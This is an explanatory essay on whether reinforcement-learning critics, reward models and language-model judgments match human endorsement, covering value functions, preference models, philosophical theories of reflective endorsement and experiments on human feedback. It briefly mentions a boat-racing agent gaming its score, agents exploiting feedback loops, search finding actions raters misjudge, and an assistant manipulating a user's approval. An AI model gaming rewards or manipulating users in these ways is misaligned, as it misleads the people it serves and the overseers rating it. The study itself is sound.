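# Whether AI Agents' Learned Value Estimates Match What People Would Endorse

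## Reward, value and the question of whether estimates match human judgment

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the agent so that its rewards add up to a higher total. Engineers have used the method for board games, video games and walking robots, and they now use it to turn language models into assistants that answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer.

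Many AI agents learn to estimate how good things are, for example how promising a board position is, how likely a half-finished program is to work, or which of two answers a reader would prefer. People make the same kinds of judgments. An agent's estimates shape what it learns to do, so it matters whether they match what a person would endorse, which means roughly the judgment that person would give with reasonable time and information. Checking this is awkward, partly because "value" refers to several different quantities in this field, and they are easy to confuse.

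### States, rewards and values

The standard vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which defines it formally in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent is in a state, s, which consists of the current situation and anything from the past that still affects the future. The agent picks an action, a, according to its policy, π, which assigns each available action a probability. It then receives a reward, r, and enters a new state.

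The reward is a single number for how good a step is in itself, and whoever sets up the task chooses it. In Sutton and Barto's examples, a can-collecting robot gets +1 for each can and 0 most of the time, and a robot in a maze gets −1 for every step until it escapes. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game.

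The return, G, adds up the rewards from some moment on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. At γ = 1 a reward next year counts as much as one today. Three more quantities build on the return:

- Value, V(s): the return to expect when the agent starts in s and follows its policy from there.
- Action value, Q(s, a): the return to expect when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows its policy after that.
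- Advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

Take somebody with a toothache. Sitting in the dentist's chair has a reward of −5, and ten months at +1 follow. Staying at home has a reward of 0 now, and ten months at −1 follow. With no discounting:

V(chair) = −5 + 10 × 1 = 5

V(home) = 0 + 10 × (−1) = −10

A state with a lower reward than another can still have a higher value, because value also includes the rewards expected later. Even in simple tasks, a state's value can differ from its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of an agent that moves at random on a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of 8.8, because the agent is then moved near an edge, where each bump gives a reward of −1. Another square gives a reward of 5 and has a slightly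 higher value of 5.3, because the agent is then moved to a square with a positive value.

If the morning when the patient decides has a reward of 0, then Q(go) = 5 and Q(stay) = −10. A patient who tosses a coin has V = −2.5, so going has an advantage of 7.5 and staying has −7.5. A patient who always goes has V = 5, so going has an advantage of 0 and staying has −15. The visit is equally good for both patients, but its advantage differs because their policies differ. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) describes the advantage as measuring an action against the policy's default behaviour. Under the best possible policy, no action has a positive advantage.

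Values are slipperier than rewards, because they depend on things outside the state. One of these is the policy. If the patient goes back to eating sweets and the ache returns after three months, the chair is worth −5 + 3 − 7 = −9. Another is the discount rate:

| State | Reward now | Value at γ = 1 | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dentist's chair | −5 | 5 | 0.9 | −4.0 |
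| At home with toothache | 0 | −10 | −5.9 | −1.0 |

At γ = 0.5, home has the higher value. Two people could agree on every reward in the table and still rank the states in opposite orders, just because one is less patient.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, relate reward and value to the older distinction between ends and means. Reward corresponds to ends, while a state can have a high value purely as a means. In their example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that sees only this choice cannot tell whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but wants to stay healthy.

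### How a critic learns

The critic is the part of an agent that estimates value, nowadays usually a neural network. It could learn by waiting: note the state, let the ten months go by, add up what happened and move the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference learning does not wait. After one step it compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, which consists of the reward that has just arrived plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, s′:

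δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

Here δ is the temporal-difference error and α is a small step size. Suppose a critic initially rates the chair at −5, counting only the pain, and rates the state after treatment at 8, when its correct value is 10. The patient sits down and receives a reward of −5. The target is now −5 + 8 = 3, so the error is 3 − (−5) = 8, and with α = 0.1 the chair's rating moves from −5 to −4.2. Over many repetitions, the later state's rating rises to 10, which raises the target to 5, and the chair's rating rises toward 5.

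The 8 in that calculation is a guess, and its error can spread to other guesses that depend on it. Schulman and colleagues address this by blending estimates that rely more on the critic with estimates that rely more on the rewards received. A setting called λ controls the mix. At 0, the calculation uses the next reward and the critic's estimate of everything after it, and at 1 it uses the full record of rewards. Relying on the critic makes training steadier, because single runs are noisy, but it introduces bias. They consider bias the worse problem because even unlimited data may not remove it.

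In a language model, each action is a token (a word or a piece of one) and the state is the text so far. Often the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the answer was right. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the use of critics has changed. PPO, the early standard algorithm, trains a critic alongside the model. GRPO, a rival algorithm, instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group average, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage. After the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, open-source developers largely dropped critics, citing the memory they use, the simplicity of training without them and the unreliability of their estimates.

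Interest in value models has since returned. Across more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally outperforms GRPO when each update uses few samples. GRPO catches up as batches grow, though it needs larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that the average reward of a group of eight attempts approximates value poorly when used as a prediction for every state along the way. A model trained without a critic has no separate component whose output researchers could compare with a person's judgment. If the model contains anything like an estimate of value, researchers must first locate it.

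### How a reward model learns

A critic takes the reward as given, but nobody knows how to write down the reward for a goal like "be helpful". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare behaviours instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned scores that accounted for their choices, while the agent trained on those scores as its reward. Thirty minutes to five hours of human time was enough for most of the tasks, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward seems hard to write by hand.

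Scores and choices connect through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise comparisons into a scale:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

If one clip scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks the first clip, the loss is 0.31 and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the person picks the second, the loss is 1.31 and training moves them closer together, with a correction about 2.7 times as strong.

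A one-point gap between two scores predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored option 73% of the time, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or 102 and 101. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that "only differences in scores matter". Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins and the absolute numbers are arbitrary. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues treated even the size of the gaps as arbitrary and rescaled the scores every 100,000 steps to keep training stable. The size of a gap reflects how reliably people pick one option over the other, not how much better that option is, so a trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a large gap.

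With language models, annotators compare answers to a prompt instead of clips, but the formula is the same. So is the difficulty that a recorded choice doesn't show whether the annotator judged how a moment feels or where it leads. In the dentist example, an annotator might compare a short clip of the chair with a short clip of the sofa at home. If the annotator goes by how each moment feels, the scores are −5 and 0, and the formula gives the chair a 0.7% chance of being chosen. If the annotator goes by where each moment leads, the scores are 5 and −10, and the chair is chosen almost every time.

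### Three outputs, one name

People use "the AI's value estimate" to mean a critic's output, a reward model's score, or a language model's answer to a question about what is good. These have different origins and can disagree even when nothing has gone wrong.

A critic forecasts how much reward one policy will collect under one reward function, or as Lambert puts it, "How much reward remains from here?" Human judgment affects this forecast only through the reward. A reward model instead scores the whole answer ("How good is this whole answer?") and predicts which answer annotators would pick. A language model can also state a judgment in text. Developers often ask for one by giving the model a question, two answers and instructions for judging them, and having it reply with the letter of the better answer. This judgment draws on everything the model has learned from human writing, but the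 same model may not act on it when making its own choices.

So in the dentist's chair example, a good critic could give the chair a value of 5. A reward model trained on people's momentary reactions could score it below the sofa, and a language model could write a sensible paragraph about going to the dentist before the problem gets worse.

These outputs overlap somewhat. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether an answer will end up correct. A critic whose only reward is a point for a correct answer predicts nearly the same thing. The remaining difference is in the training data. Outcome reward models learn from a fixed set of labelled answers, while critics usually learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, so their targets shift as the policy changes. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) deliberately uses a critic as a reward model. Its method takes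 a critic from an ordinary training run on mathematics, freezes and calibrates it, and then continues training with the critic's value as the only reward, so the agent is trained to maximise a forecast of success.

### What it takes for an estimate to track a judgment

A critic's estimates match a person's judgment only if the critic predicts the rewards well and the rewards reflect what the person cares about. Either condition can fail without the other. Suppose no sensor detects the toothache, so the reward leaves it out and all the later months count as 0 whatever the patient does. The dentist's chair is then worth −5 and home is worth 0. A critic that predicts these rewards perfectly ranks home above the chair, even though the patient would disagree.

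People don't have numerical values like these in mind, so it makes sense to compare rankings instead. An estimate matches a person's judgment over a set of states when it ranks them as the person would. Comparing rankings also fits the mathematics, because adding the same amount to every Bradley-Terry score changes no prediction, and doubling every reward leaves the same policies optimal.

When an agent's actions have uncertain results, as they nearly always do, the ranking has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. The scales 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 100 rank three outcomes identically, but they disagree about a coin toss between the worst and the best. The toss is exactly as good as the middle outcome on the first scale and fifty times as good on the second. Marklund and colleagues rely on the standard result that two scales rank all such gambles alike only when one can be turned into the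 other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant.

In practice, testing how well a critic ranks actions also reveals more than testing how well it predicts returns. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) examined critics in language agents that work through simulated household chores and online shopping. They stopped an agent partway through a task, sampled several possible next actions, played each one out several times and checked whether the critic ranked the actions as the measured returns did. The critics ranked actions fairly well near the end of a task, but far from the end their rankings were close to chance, even for critics that retained some ability to predict returns. This is probably because a critic can make decent predictions overall by telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two actions in the same task.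 Because the rankings were compared with measured returns, the result concerns only whether the critics predict their reward, not whether that reward suits people.

Value estimates can still agree with a person's judgments on one set of states because of a shortcut. To track those judgments, the estimates must keep ordering states as the person would when circumstances change. Suppose an estimate always ranks the dentist's chair above the sofa. It agrees with patients who have a toothache. If their teeth were healthy, or their dentist had just lost his licence, their ranking would reverse but the estimate's would not. An estimate that tracks their judgment would change with relevant factors, such as the ache and the dentist's skill, but not with irrelevant ones, such as the waiting room's wallpaper. Testing more patients with toothache would not reveal the difference, so a test has to vary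 the circumstances deliberately.

A critic's estimates can also become outdated, because value depends on the policy and training keeps changing the policy. Liu and colleagues saw something like this instability. The ranking of actions improved overall during training, but not steadily, and the critic's error fell at first and later rose again.

Three questions follow. Do the value estimates that AI systems learn match the judgments of the people those systems are supposed to serve? When they differ, is it because the estimate is poor, the person was judging something else, or the person's judgment has changed? And if an estimate does match what people would endorse, how much does that help in specifying what an AI should value?

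## What it means for a person to endorse a state

People give different verdicts on the same thing depending on when someone asks them and what they know. A claim that an AI's value estimate matches what a person "would endorse" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which verdict counts. Endorsement depends on four things, which work like the inputs of a function:

E(p, x, t, c)

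- p is the person who judges.
- x is what the person judges: a state, an action or a plan.
- t is the time of the judgment.
- c is the conditions: what the person knows and how much they have reflected.

The output is a verdict for or against x, or a ranking of x against its alternatives. Approval is the verdict the person gives with the information they have at that moment, without any improvement to the conditions. In a hindsight judgment, t falls after the outcome and c includes it.

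### How one change reverses the verdict

Suppose Anna has a drug addiction. She wants a dose tonight but wishes she didn't want it. Ben has a bad knee and is considering an operation that will hurt for weeks but should let him walk normally again. In each row below, only one of the four inputs changes.

| Input that changes | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Anna is for a dose tonight. Her sister, who knows the same facts, is against it. | Ben is for the operation. His father, who would sooner limp than spend weeks in pain, is against it. |
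| Object | She is for a dose tonight but against a dose every night for a year. | He is for having the operation but against the state of lying awake in pain after it. |
| Time | At breakfast she is against tonight's dose. At ten in the evening she is for it. | A week before the operation he is for it. On the second night after it he is against it. |
| Information and reflection | She is for the dose until a friend tells her this batch contains poison. | He is for the operation until he learns that physiotherapy works as well. |

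The example of Ben changing his mind over time assumes that his surgeon had told him exactly how much the knee would hurt, so he learned no new facts on the second night. One could object that living through pain gives a kind of information that no description can supply in advance. Six months later Ben may be glad he had the operation, but by then he is judging at a later time and also knows how the knee healed. Experiments that compare immediate and later judgments have to separate the effect of time from the effect of knowing the outcome.

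### Approval, choice and informed preference

Approval is the easiest verdict to collect, since annotators give it whenever they pick between two answers, but it is less clear what their approval records. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a "preference" is mathematically an ordering of two options. That ordering can represent a disposition to choose one option, liking it more, or judging it better all things considered. Anna chooses the drug most nights, but she may no longer enjoy it, and she judges that on the whole she would be better off without it.

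Another candidate is choice. Economists call the preferences they infer from behaviour "revealed", and AI researchers often infer them with a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and β measures how reliably they choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use.

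Suppose Anna takes the drug on nine nights out of ten. With β = 1, odds of 9 to 1 imply that taking it is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than abstaining. The tenth night, when she abstains and is proud of it, counts as a random error. Reversing the signs of β and every utility gives exactly the same probabilities, but then Anna prefers abstaining and systematically acts against that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out such readings.

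Informed preference improves the conditions, c, by giving the person accurate information. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. He also imagines not wanting pineapple because he has never tasted it, though he would love it. In both cases, what the person would want if informed seems a better guide to their good than what they want now.

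Information corrects mistakes about the facts, but Anna may know everything about the drug and still want it. Following David Hume, Gabriel (2020) makes the general point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that a person can be fully informed and reason soundly about means while pursuing any end, including harm to themselves or others.

### Wanting not to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt addressed cases like Anna's in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to act on it.

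Anna has a second-order volition against the drug, so in this sense she doesn't endorse taking it, however strong her craving. Frankfurt also describes an addict who is delighted with his addiction, and who therefore endorses taking the drug. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", has no view about which of his desires he should act on, so he neither endorses taking the drug nor rejects it.

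On Frankfurt's approach, Anna judges her desire for the drug instead of the drug itself. That judgment can mislead too. A man whose parents taught him that dancing is sinful may wish he had no urge to dance, and it isn't obvious that the wish represents him better than the urge does. We could ask whether he endorses the wish, but then we could ask whether he endorses that endorsement, and there is no natural place to stop.

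### The advice of an idealised self

Informed preference is also flawed because a person's fully informed self can lack desires that the actual person should have. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the showtimes, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look. The pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author use this example in a post on the forum LessWrong to explain why several philosophers ask what the informed self would want the actual person to want or do, rather than what it would want for itself. The philosopher Connie Rosati named these views ideal-advisor theories.

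Peter Railton, for example, identifies a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he saw his situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) illustrates this with Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who craves milk. The blog post *Peter Railton's Naturalistic Reductionism* (2016) explains that water would make Lonnie feel better and milk would make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants, and that he could learn this from experience. A fully informed advisor can also allow for Anna's weaknesses. It might tell her to leave her cash at home in the evening, even though the advisor itself has no craving.

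Michael Smith applied a similar test to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Roughly, a person has reason to do what a fully rational version of them would want them to do. Smith also expected fully rational people to converge on the same ends. Railton's account of a person's good doesn't need that assumption, since two people's advisors can recommend different lives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in 2004 with "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster". Crazy88 and their co-author note that ideal-advisor theories define what is good for someone, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky's proposal, applied to one person, is instead a way to find out what is good for them, and it could be useful even if it is only approximately right.

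### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a decision rule for AI based on reflective judgment. His approval-directed agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person named Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh judges actions one at a time, so nobody has to define a judge who can evaluate the entire future of the world.

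Hugh's judgment limits how well Arthur can do. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes in this setup to do less damage than mistakes in an agent's goal. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would act half-heartedly and somebody would notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it against its users' wishes. He also recognised that an agent searching for high ratings could find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them.

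The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and expects Hugh's rating to depend on whether it does. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, −1,000 for crossing one that collapses and 0.9 for the detour, the expected rating for crossing is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur takes the detour.

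The rule must also specify how long Hugh should think. Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time might change a person's priorities or convince them that they live in a simulation. He was more comfortable with what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. On this view, more reflection helps only up to a point, after which the verdict may no longer be recognisably Hugh's.

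### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel asks a broader question, which is what an AI should align with. He distinguishes six answers and finds difficulties with each.

| Target | What the AI does | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | It may be too literal. An agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles and never finished the race. |
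| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can intend harmful things or act on false beliefs, and a very fast AI can't wait for constant direction. |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Behaviour reflects addiction and malice, and people in deprived circumstances may learn to want less. It also reveals little about rare situations such as emergencies. |
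| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences that they observe, and harmful ends can survive the correction. |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing can be in a person's interest, and different people's interests conflict. |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to choose the values, and it is unclear who has the right to. |

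Interests don't depend on what anyone endorses. A drug can harm Anna's interests by damaging her liver even if no version of Anna minds. Values add a moral standard that one person's endorsement may not meet, because a thief could be well informed, think for a long time and still endorse stealing. Gabriel favours aligning AI with principles, partly because principles can combine a person's directions with limits on harm to others. He looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse on reflection, so the relevant p is a whole population.

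### Objections to idealised judges

Ideal-advisor theories assume that each person has one idealised self to consult. Sobel argued in 1994 that a person has many, because their outlook changes over time and each outlook has its own idealised version. These versions may disagree. Choosing one seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a rule for trade-offs. David Velleman raised a related problem in 1988: information has to be presented in some form, and the form affects how a person reacts. Anna might react differently to a table of overdose rates than to a film of an overdose, even if both were accurate.

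Crazy88 and the co-author reply by proposing a "parliament", an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate versions of a person that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and some of these versions would then vote and trade with one another. They concede that the choice of members matters, because if most of the lives a person could lead would drive them insane, most members chosen at random would be insane.

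The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would instead assign weights to a person's past, present and future selves. Saarinen (2024), in *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*, works through an example about saving for retirement:

| Share of income saved | Past self | Present self | Future self | Equal weights | Half the weight on the future self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.3 | 7.25 |
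| 10% | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, saving 10% comes out best, and if the future self gets half the weight, saving 15% does. Pettigrew gives no fixed rule for setting the weights, but he offers considerations such as how much a past self sacrificed and how many beliefs and hopes a future self will share. Both replies offer a way to reach a verdict when idealised selves disagree, but somebody still has to decide which selves count and by how much.

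Sobel raised a more basic doubt about whether a fully informed viewpoint is possible. For example, an advisor comparing all the first kisses a person might have would need to know what each is like, but after several kisses it could no longer experience one as a first. He considered an advisor that lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers every memory at the end. He objected that the lives might feel quite different in memory from how they felt when lived, and that the process might drive the advisor insane.

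Rosati made a similar point about character. Some choices are between becoming a sympathetic person and becoming an obtuse one. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, replies that she shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to advisors who know everything about the options, and not to a theory based on what people would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing.

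This limited version suits comparisons with AI estimates better because researchers can give a person the relevant facts and an afternoon to think, then record the verdict, whereas nobody can consult a person who has lived every possible life. But the verdict is limited by what the person can imagine, so two equally reasonable people may differ because only one of them can picture a long recovery.

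Even if the advisor exists, a person may not care what it wants. Rosati observes that an advisor needs empathy to understand how a person's bluntness hurts their friends, but the person may lack empathy and so have no interest in what the advisor wants. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-loving version of them would want it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting a person's ideals as part of their motivation. Anna's wish to be free of the drug would then be a motivation of her own that the advisor can build on.

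Sobel also worried that an advisor used to a far better existence might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as someone might think the same of their own life after severe brain damage. Crazy88 and the co-author admit that the parliament doesn't clearly solve this problem.

David Enoch asks why we should idealise a person's desires if those desires determine what is good for them. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong and there would be nothing to repair. Enoch concludes that idealising desires makes sense only if there are already facts about what is good for people, which idealised desires help us detect.

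Sobel answers that idealisation does aim at existing facts, namely facts about what the options would be like. Someone who wants an option because they picture it wrongly wants the imagined version, not the real one. He compares idealisation to an ice-cream tasting, where rinsing the mouth between flavours helps people find out which they like best, even if no flavour is objectively better. This reply justifies giving people accurate information about their options. It gives less support to changing their temperament or extending their reflection indefinitely, because these can alter what a person likes as well as what they know.

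### Whether there is always a fact to match

Suppose a team builds a procedure that predicts what Anna would endorse after a day's reflection. *Learning values, or defining them?* recommends asking whether such a procedure is a good definition of human values. It argues that people tend to see these procedures as attempts to find a person's true values, and their flaws as failures to converge on them, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true values. If the procedure is a definition, another team could choose a week's reflection and get a different verdict without contradicting the first.

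In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) think that people can discover what they value. People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it and were disappointed, which suggests that they have beliefs about their own values and that these beliefs can be wrong. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are evidence about those values. For example, someone tries escamoles, enjoys the taste and concludes that the dish is good. Then they learn that it is made of ant larvae, feel disgust and lower their estimate of its value. Hearing that the dish is healthy raises the estimate again without any new reward, because they already believe that health is valuable.

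A person who feels disgust at eating larvae may discount it on reflection, because people have an automatic aversion to eating insects. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Suppose the person initially thinks there is a 50% chance that eating larvae conflicts with their values, and expects to feel disgust 80% of the time if it does and 20% if it doesn't. Feeling disgust raises the probability to 80%. If they then learn that they would feel disgust at eating any insect regardless of their values, the disgust is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to 50%.

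Anna could reason the same way. The drug produces a strong reward signal, but she knows that it acts directly on her brain, so the signal is weak evidence of what she values. To discount the signal this way, though, she must already have some idea of which signals reflect her values. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a similar difficulty for any system that learns its final values, since judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that neither the rewards nor the expected values represented in a mind fully capture what the person values.

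A follow-up post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compares values to a fictional character. People can learn about Harry Potter and hold beliefs about him even though he doesn't physically exist. The comparison allows for facts about values, but it also suggests that a person's values may leave some questions open, just as the books establish which school Harry attends but not what he ate on days they don't describe.

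What a person would endorse on reflection could depend on the order in which they hear arguments. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses the goal of using human behaviour to learn a single formula for everything people care about. In the comments, readers consider a person who would adopt different life goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments she heard. If she would think carefully in either case, there are at least two answers to what she would endorse on reflection. Starting from the person as she is today narrows the range of answers but may not reduce it to one.

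Saarinen reviews ways to proceed without a fixed answer. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms consider two people, Alice and Bob, who both want the last cookie. Nobody can measure their enjoyment on a common scale, so there is no fact about who would enjoy it more. Each estimates how much is at stake for Alice relative to Bob, and they take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree. The agreement is a convention, and different starting estimates might have led to another. Abram Demski proposes successive groups of AI judges, where each group helps select the next and can revise the standards for judging. The process can settle when new groups stop differing from old ones, but it can always start again.

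Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that using preferences as a stand-in for values is part of the problem. People often construct a preference when they face a choice, by applying richer ideas such as honesty, health or beauty. A record of the choice leaves out those reasons. If Ben picks one surgeon over another, an AI can't predict what he would think of a third without knowing whether he cared about skill or waiting time. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences.

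A person may prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Improving one option slightly can show whether the person finds them equally good. If so, an extra hundred dollars a year in the democracy should decide the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward model that learns only from forced choices would give the two countries similar scores, as if the person were indifferent. A test of whether an AI's estimates match human judgment should therefore let people answer that they can't rank the options.

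How a match comes about also matters. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so we can't tell whether a system respects people or shapes what they want by checking whether it satisfies the preferences they express. If an assistant talked Anna into approving of her nightly dose, its estimate would match her approval perfectly.

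Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead follow standards that fit its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. If Anna asked such an assistant to help her buy the drug, it would do what people expect of a good assistant, regardless of which of her desires was strongest that evening. Those standards still come from human judgments, so people would have to decide who negotiates them, when to revise them, and what the negotiators need to know first.

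## Whether human judgments express reward, value or advantage

Someone who watches an agent and says "good" may mean that the agent's situation is good in itself, that the situation will lead to good outcomes, or that the agent chose well given its options. In reinforcement learning, these are judgments of reward, value and advantage, respectively. A recorded judgment usually doesn't show which one the person meant, but training software has to treat it as one of the three.

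Suppose a dog is learning to walk home along a garden path. Entering the house earns 10, and every other step costs 1. The dog is two steps from the door, so under the best policy its position has a value of −1 + 10 = 9. It can step forward or back:

| Step | Reward | Value of the tile it reaches | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | −1 | 10 | −1 + 10 − 9 = 0 |
| Back | −1 | 8 | −1 + 8 − 9 = −2 |

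An owner who judges by reward dislikes both steps equally. An owner who judges by value praises both, because even the tile further back is close to home. An owner who judges by advantage objects only to the step back.

The difference matters if the dog treats the owner's scores as rewards and tries to maximize their total. The dog can step back and then forward again, returning to where it started. If the scores are values, this loop earns it 8 + 9 = 17, and it can repeat the loop forever instead of going home. If the scores are advantages, the loop gives a total of −2, the same as its true reward. The totals match because an advantage here is the step's reward plus the change in value, and the changes in value cancel out around a loop.

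### How people use praise and punishment

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, put people in almost exactly this situation. Thirty-nine participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house, and a garden filled the other four tiles. In each of 24 trials, participants watched a new dog make one move and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with "doing nothing" in the middle. Together, the trials covered every possible move.

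Ho and colleagues then added up the responses along a loop that goes up the path, turns right, comes down through the garden and returns to the start. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave the loop a positive total. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible would keep walking this loop and never enter the house. About nine in ten participants also said a dog would rather get two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so they didn't think the dogs were indifferent to praise.

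People given the same instructions and the same nine tiles meant different things by a treat. Seventeen rewarded moves that were right for getting home and punished moves that were wrong, which is close to judging by advantage. Another seventeen rewarded any move onto the path, even one leading away from the house, as if path tiles were good in themselves. Only one participant's feedback would have taught a reward-maximising dog to go home.

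Even the people who judged moves as right or wrong weren't reporting exact advantages. Under the best policy, a correct move has an advantage of 0 and a wrong move has a negative one, so the advantages around a loop can't have a positive total. These teachers got the sign of the feedback right, but their treats were too large, or their punishments too small, to prevent loops with a positive total.

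In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight days while it improved on a fixed schedule. On the last day the dog walked the loop, and the average total had fallen to +0.67. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, extended the training so that the dog behaved perfectly for seven straight days. The loop's total fell to +0.19, not reliably different from zero, though people still rewarded the individual correct moves. They may have been weaning the dog off treats. Praise would also fade if people judged each move against what the dog usually does, since a correct move is no improvement for a dog that always makes it.

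The 2019 experiments also tested whether people would change their feedback when a learner exploited it. In one, 180 people each trained one of six learning algorithms, presented as dogs. Four were designed to maximise reward, and the other two treated each response as evidence of which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught these two the whole task. The reward-maximising algorithms learned to stay on the path but lingered there collecting treats, and their teachers didn't cut the rewards that kept them there. A simulated teacher that mainly rewarded entering the house could train all six, so the task itself was not too hard.

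Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports later experiments that support this, in which people expected a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. For an AI trained on human feedback, this means a high score is often a comment on what the agent just did, and the person giving it may not want the agent to seek out more situations where it would earn the same score.

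### How people compare pieces of behaviour

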